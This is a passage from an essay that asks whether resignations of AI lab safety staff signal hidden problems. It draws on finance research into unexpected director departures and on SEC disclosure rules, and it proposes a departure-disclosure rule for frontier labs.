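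Growth alone will also produce more resignations. If 18% of a lab's researchers leave each year, it loses 90 when it has 500 researchers and 180 when it has 1,000. The number who criticise the lab as they leave will probably double too. On this view, a growing list of former safety staff shows mainly that the labs now employ more safety staff.

That is a good explanation for steady departures, but not for one group losing nearly half its members in a few months. Moving to a rival can also reflect a judgement about safety. Axios listed a company's leadership, and whether it will use its power responsibly, among the things top researchers consider when choosing an employer. Leike and Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic, which presents itself as the more cautious company.

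Anthropic's popularity with engineers isn't enough to show that its new employees were worried about safety. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse, and for DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. If safety complaints explained these moves, you would expect DeepMind to have drawn at least as much public criticism as OpenAI, but Fortune reported that most of the criticism was aimed at OpenAI. SignalFire attributed some of the movement to Anthropic being "the hot new startup". Engels gave clearer evidence of his motives when he joined METR, a nonprofit, instead of accepting offers from Anthropic or OpenAI.

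OpenAI could do a lot to settle the question by publishing yearly turnover for its safety researchers and for similarly experienced researchers on other teams. If both groups had lost nearly half their members in 2024, safety concerns would be a poor explanation for the departures. If only the safety group had, rival offers would be a less convincing explanation, unless rivals had been recruiting safety researchers specifically.

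The departures mattered for OpenAI's safety work whatever caused them. Sixteen people can supervise fewer experiments than 30, and those who left took years of experience with them. New employees could have made up for some of the loss, but Kokotajlo's figures cover only the original group and don't show how many replacements OpenAI had hired.

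## What do resignations in other professions reveal about hidden trouble?

Too few safety staff have left frontier labs for anyone to measure how often a resignation comes before a scandal. Finance researchers can measure this for directors of listed American companies. These companies name their directors every year, so researchers can match each departure with later lawsuits, corrected accounts and share prices, which are all public. Most of their studies concern independent directors, who oversee a company's managers but don't otherwise work for it.

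### Directors who leave unexpectedly

*Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015) followed 2,282 companies from 1999 to 2010. Independent directors left these companies 7,154 times, most often because they had reached retirement age.

To find the departures that needed another explanation, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate each director's chance of staying another year, based on facts such as age, other jobs, missed meetings and the company's recent performance. If a director with more than a 75% chance of staying left anyway, they counted the departure as a surprise. About 30% of departures qualified. They then looked for trouble at each company over the next 12 months.

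| Event in the next 12 months | Average rate | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Company corrects its accounts because of irregularities | 1.6% | 0.4 percentage points |
| Shareholders sue, alleging fraud | 3.8% | 0.9 points |
| Share price has an extremely bad month | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or an acquisition that investors dislike | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

After a director left unexpectedly, the chance of at least one bad event at the company rose from a little under one in five to a little over one in five, but it did not rise after expected departures. The increase corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so someone who thought a hidden problem was 10% likely would revise the estimate to about 12%. Only about 2% of the companies that unexpectedly lost a director had to correct their accounts for irregularities in the following year.

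The departures could have caused the trouble, since a board that loses a good director may supervise managers less well. To test this, the researchers looked at 124 directors who died in office, because a death is also a sudden loss but is unrelated to what the director knew. If losing a director caused the problems, these deaths should have led to them too, and for the most part they didn't. The researchers concluded that directors tend to leave because they expect trouble and want to protect their reputations or avoid the extra work. The evidence was less clear for extreme falls in share price, which the loss of a director may partly cause.

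Hardly any of these directors said something was wrong. In a smaller set of announcements that the researchers examined closely, only two of the directors who left unexpectedly cited a disagreement with management. Most of the others gave no reason, or a personal one such as having too many commitments. Investors seem to have underestimated the signal. Share prices typically fell by 0.4% to 0.7% around the announcement, but over the next year the companies' shares underperformed those of companies that had lost no director by about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a month.

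### Directors who say why

Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, studied 52 resignations that independent directors announced in the press between 1990 and 2003. They compared them with 52 randomly chosen cases in which a director had left without any announcement. They sorted the public resignations by the reason given:

- "Busy" resignations cited other work, health, family or lack of time.
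- "Conflict" resignations cited uncooperative managers, an investigation or lawsuit, or poor results. This group also included directors who were selling their shares and those who gave no reason at all.

Each group contained 26 announcements. Share prices fell by an average of 3.1% over the three days after a conflict resignation, and didn't change significantly after a busy one. Seven companies left the stock exchange within about six months, all from the conflict group. Two had filed for bankruptcy, and the financial regulator had taken another to court for overstating its revenue, but two others had been bought. The companies that survived often replaced senior managers, and on average the conflict group's shares beat the market over those six months.

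Directors in the conflict group were more likely than the others to be finance professionals and to have served on the committees that oversee accounts or pay. Their companies also showed signs of having inflated their earnings. The directors who criticised therefore tended to have jobs that let them see the problem, which is a reason to check a departing researcher's job too.

About 13% of the announcements gave no reason. Share prices fell by an average of 1% after these, but the median fall was only 0.05%, so a few large drops probably account for most of the average. Dewally and Peck put these cases in the conflict group partly because investors had reacted badly to them, which makes the fall in prices across that group less surprising.

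A larger study, *Boardroom brawls* (Agrawal and Chen, 2017), used directors' resignation letters instead of press reports. According to *Boardroom Brawls*, Gerdes's University of Alabama article about an early draft, the researchers found about 1,100 resignations that came with a letter and traced 181 of them to a dispute. Share prices fell significantly when the disputes became public, and the companies were more likely to face removal from the stock exchange within a year. The fall was larger when the director who left was also an insider at the company. Investors may have thought that insiders knew more, or they may have expected losing an executive to hurt the company more than losing a part-time overseer.

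Researchers disagree about how much outsiders can learn from the stated reason for a resignation, beyond the resignation itself. Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth*, found that directors tended to hide their reasons behind harmless explanations that nobody could check. In one working paper, Bar-Hava and colleagues reported that companies did worse when the reason was ambiguous, uncheckable or missing. But in another version they found no relation between the type of reason and the company's later performance, and lawsuits became more likely whatever the director had said. Small changes in how researchers classify the reasons may change the result, so these studies are weak grounds for concluding that a vague explanation is more ominous than a clear one.

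### What the law makes companies reveal

When a director leaves a listed company, the company has four business days to report it to the SEC, the US financial regulator, under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K. If the director resigned over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the report must briefly describe the circumstances. The company must also give the director a copy, and if the director writes back to dispute the account, the company must publish the letter within two business days.

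Before August 2004, according to Gerdes, a company had to disclose a director's disagreement only if the director described it in a letter and asked for it to be made public. Now the company must disclose it if an executive knows it is why the director resigned. The change seems to have increased disclosure, at least at first. Dewally and Peck noted that an earlier version of Agrawal and Chen's sample covered 1995 to 2006, but more than 42% of its cases came from the last two years, compared with the 17% or so expected if disputes were spread evenly. Boards may also have argued more after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, so the rule might not explain the whole increase.

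The effect is hard to see in recent filings by large companies. Eckstein and Granov (2024), in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, collected 3,825 resignations that S&P 500 companies reported between 2016 and 2024. Only four filings, or 0.1%, mentioned a disagreement. This figure somewhat understates compliance, because the sample includes executives, whose disagreements companies don't have to describe, and because many directors leave on good terms.

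But some companies seem to have left disagreements out. In 2022 Meta reported that Peter Thiel would not stand for re-election to its board and mentioned no dispute. Eckstein and Granov cite later reports that, before he left, he had objected at a board meeting to the company's spending on virtual worlds. He may have had other reasons for leaving, so this doesn't prove that Meta broke the rule. The case against Hewlett-Packard was clearer. Thomas Perkins resigned in 2006 because he objected to the board's decision to ask another director to leave. The company's filing didn't mention his objection, and the SEC took action against the company.

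Even an honest filing can be vague. When four directors left the laboratory equipment company Bio-Rad in 2017, the filing attributed their resignations to disagreements about "executive personnel and corporate governance matters". A reader couldn't tell whether they objected to a chief executive's bonus or to a cover-up. By contrast, Steven Shulman's 2022 letter to Walgreens, filed under the same legal requirement, explained that the company would not classify him as independent and had therefore kept him out of several board meetings.

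When a director resigns, the company has reasons to write as little as possible, since a public quarrel can lower the share price and attract lawsuits. Directors who protest may get a reputation as troublemakers and lose the chance of other board seats. Directors of companies registered in Delaware, as many large ones are, also have a legal worry, because two court decisions there in 2013 suggested that resigning from a troubled company might make them personally liable for failing in their duties. The law firm Perkins Coie (2024) advises resigning directors to leave in a "clear and amicable" way. Directors who follow such advice may write a polite letter whether or not anything is wrong.

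### Auditors, lawyers and public officials

When the auditor that checks a company's accounts leaves, Item 4.01 of Form 8-K requires the company to report whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed. The difference matters because a company may dismiss an auditor to save money, but an auditor who resigns gives up a paying client. The company must also disclose particular kinds of trouble, such as a warning from the auditor that it could no longer rely on what managers told it. The company must ask the auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with what the company reported, and publish the letter.

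The company doesn't have to give the reason for the change, so an auditor can still leave without a public explanation. But specific questions are harder to answer vaguely than a request to describe "the circumstances" in your own words.

Lawyers have a way to warn people without revealing confidential facts. A lawyer who discovers that a client is using their work to commit fraud may have to stop representing the client, but must still keep the client's information confidential. In a "noisy withdrawal", the lawyer announces the withdrawal and disowns a document they prepared, such as a legal opinion given to a bank. The bank doesn't learn what the lawyer discovered, but it knows which document to stop trusting. In 2002 the SEC proposed making some lawyers notify it when they withdrew in this way. Many lawyers objected that clients would stop confiding in them, and the SEC never adopted the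 proposal.

A departing safety researcher could do something similar by publicly withdrawing support for a particular system card. In the imaginary case of Model K, a researcher could write "I no longer stand behind the testing section of Model K's system card" without revealing any test results, and journalists would know which model and tests to ask about. The company might still argue that the statement hinted at confidential information, so the researcher would need legal advice first.

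Senior government officials face a choice much like that of safety staff, because they often resign over policy and know things they can't repeat. In their 1975 book *Resignation in Protest*, Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck found that most American officials who resigned left quietly, and that those who protested publicly seldom returned to high office. British ministers had an easier time, because a minister who resigns usually remains a member of Parliament, can explain the decision there without fear of a lawsuit, and may well return to government later. People seem more willing to explain a resignation when they can do so safely and still have a career to go back to.

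### How far the comparison holds

A safety researcher's resignation might be expected to reveal less than a director's, because directors have legal duties to shareholders and a right to see the company's accounts, while a researcher may see only one project. But directors meet only about a dozen times a year and rely on managers for much of what they know. Leike knew firsthand how much computing power his team received, while OpenAI's directors had to learn of Microsoft's test in India from someone else.

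Directors and AI safety researchers also have different motives for resigning. A director who expects an accounting scandal can protect their reputation by leaving before it breaks. A researcher who expects AI to kill everyone gains no such protection, so they are more likely to leave to change what happens, or because they no longer want to take part. Researchers who want to be heard will choose more dramatic words than directors who hope for another board seat.

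The biggest difference is how outsiders find out who was right. They can see whether a company corrects its accounts within a year, but many AI warnings are about systems that don't exist yet, and no similar event will settle them. If a lab has no disaster in the year after a resignation, that is weak evidence about a forecast for the next decade. The studies of directors are a better guide to complaints about the present, such as a missing test, weak security or a broken promise of computing power.

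These studies would also be difficult to repeat with AI staff. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Fahlenbrach and colleagues found, you would need roughly 2,600 surprise departures and as many comparison cases. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and several departures from the same lab in one year would share the same outcome.

### A disclosure rule for safety staff

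Legislators could adapt Item 5.02 for frontier labs. When the head of a safety team left, the lab would have four business days to report the departure and describe any disagreement about safety that its executives knew of. The person leaving could add a letter, which the lab would have to publish.

This rule would have applied to Leike in May 2024. He had complained to Murati about computing power, so OpenAI's leadership knew of the disagreement. But the company could have complied by writing that he left after "disagreements about research priorities", which is no more specific than his own thread. The rule would work better if it copied the questions put to auditors. For example, labs could have to answer whether the person had objected to the release of a particular model, reported a missed test, or complained that the company had not kept a public commitment. A lab could then be penalized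 for falsely answering "no", whereas a bland phrase is hard to prove false.

A rule that depends on what executives know gives them a reason not to ask why people leave. The rule could require the lab to hold exit interviews, but people who fear for their careers may say nothing there either. Dave Morton, Tesla's chief accounting officer, resigned in 2018 after less than a month and raised no concerns in his exit interview. Eckstein and Granov cite later reports that he felt executives had ignored his worries about Elon Musk's plan to take the company private.

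Deciding whom to cover would also be hard. A rule limited to team leaders would miss Kokotajlo, who did not lead a team, and one limited to safety staff would miss Coxon. If the rule covered every researcher, labs would have to report hundreds of ordinary technical arguments, which readers might mistake for evidence of wrongdoing. Covering team leaders and anyone who signs off on a model's safety tests seems a reasonable compromise, because those people are the most likely to know of a serious problem.

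If publishing the details would be dangerous, the lab could send the full account to a regulator and make public only the kind of dispute and the system involved. That would resemble a noisy withdrawal, except that a regulator with legal powers would have the facts.

A departing employee might also write an unfair letter, so it would help to publish the company's reply beside it. Eckstein and Granov point out that companies can sue directors who make false accusations in bad faith, but a researcher with an honest complaint may be just as frightened of a lawsuit from a very rich employer as a dishonest one. Any rule would need to protect people who had reasonable grounds for what they wrote.

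Enforcement may be the hardest part of a disclosure rule. Fahlenbrach and colleagues could find only 56% of the directors' departures from 2005 onwards in a database of Form 8-K announcements. Some of the other companies had announced the departure in a different document, but others had apparently broken the rule. Eckstein and Granov add that the SEC seldom punishes a company solely for breaking it. If labs expected the same leniency, most would probably give a stock reason for their safety leaders' departures, such as "to pursue other opportunities".

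Even bland reports would be useful if labs had to file one for every departure from a covered job. Outsiders could then count the safety leaders who left each company, including those who never posted anything, instead of relying on estimates from former employees such as Kokotajlo.
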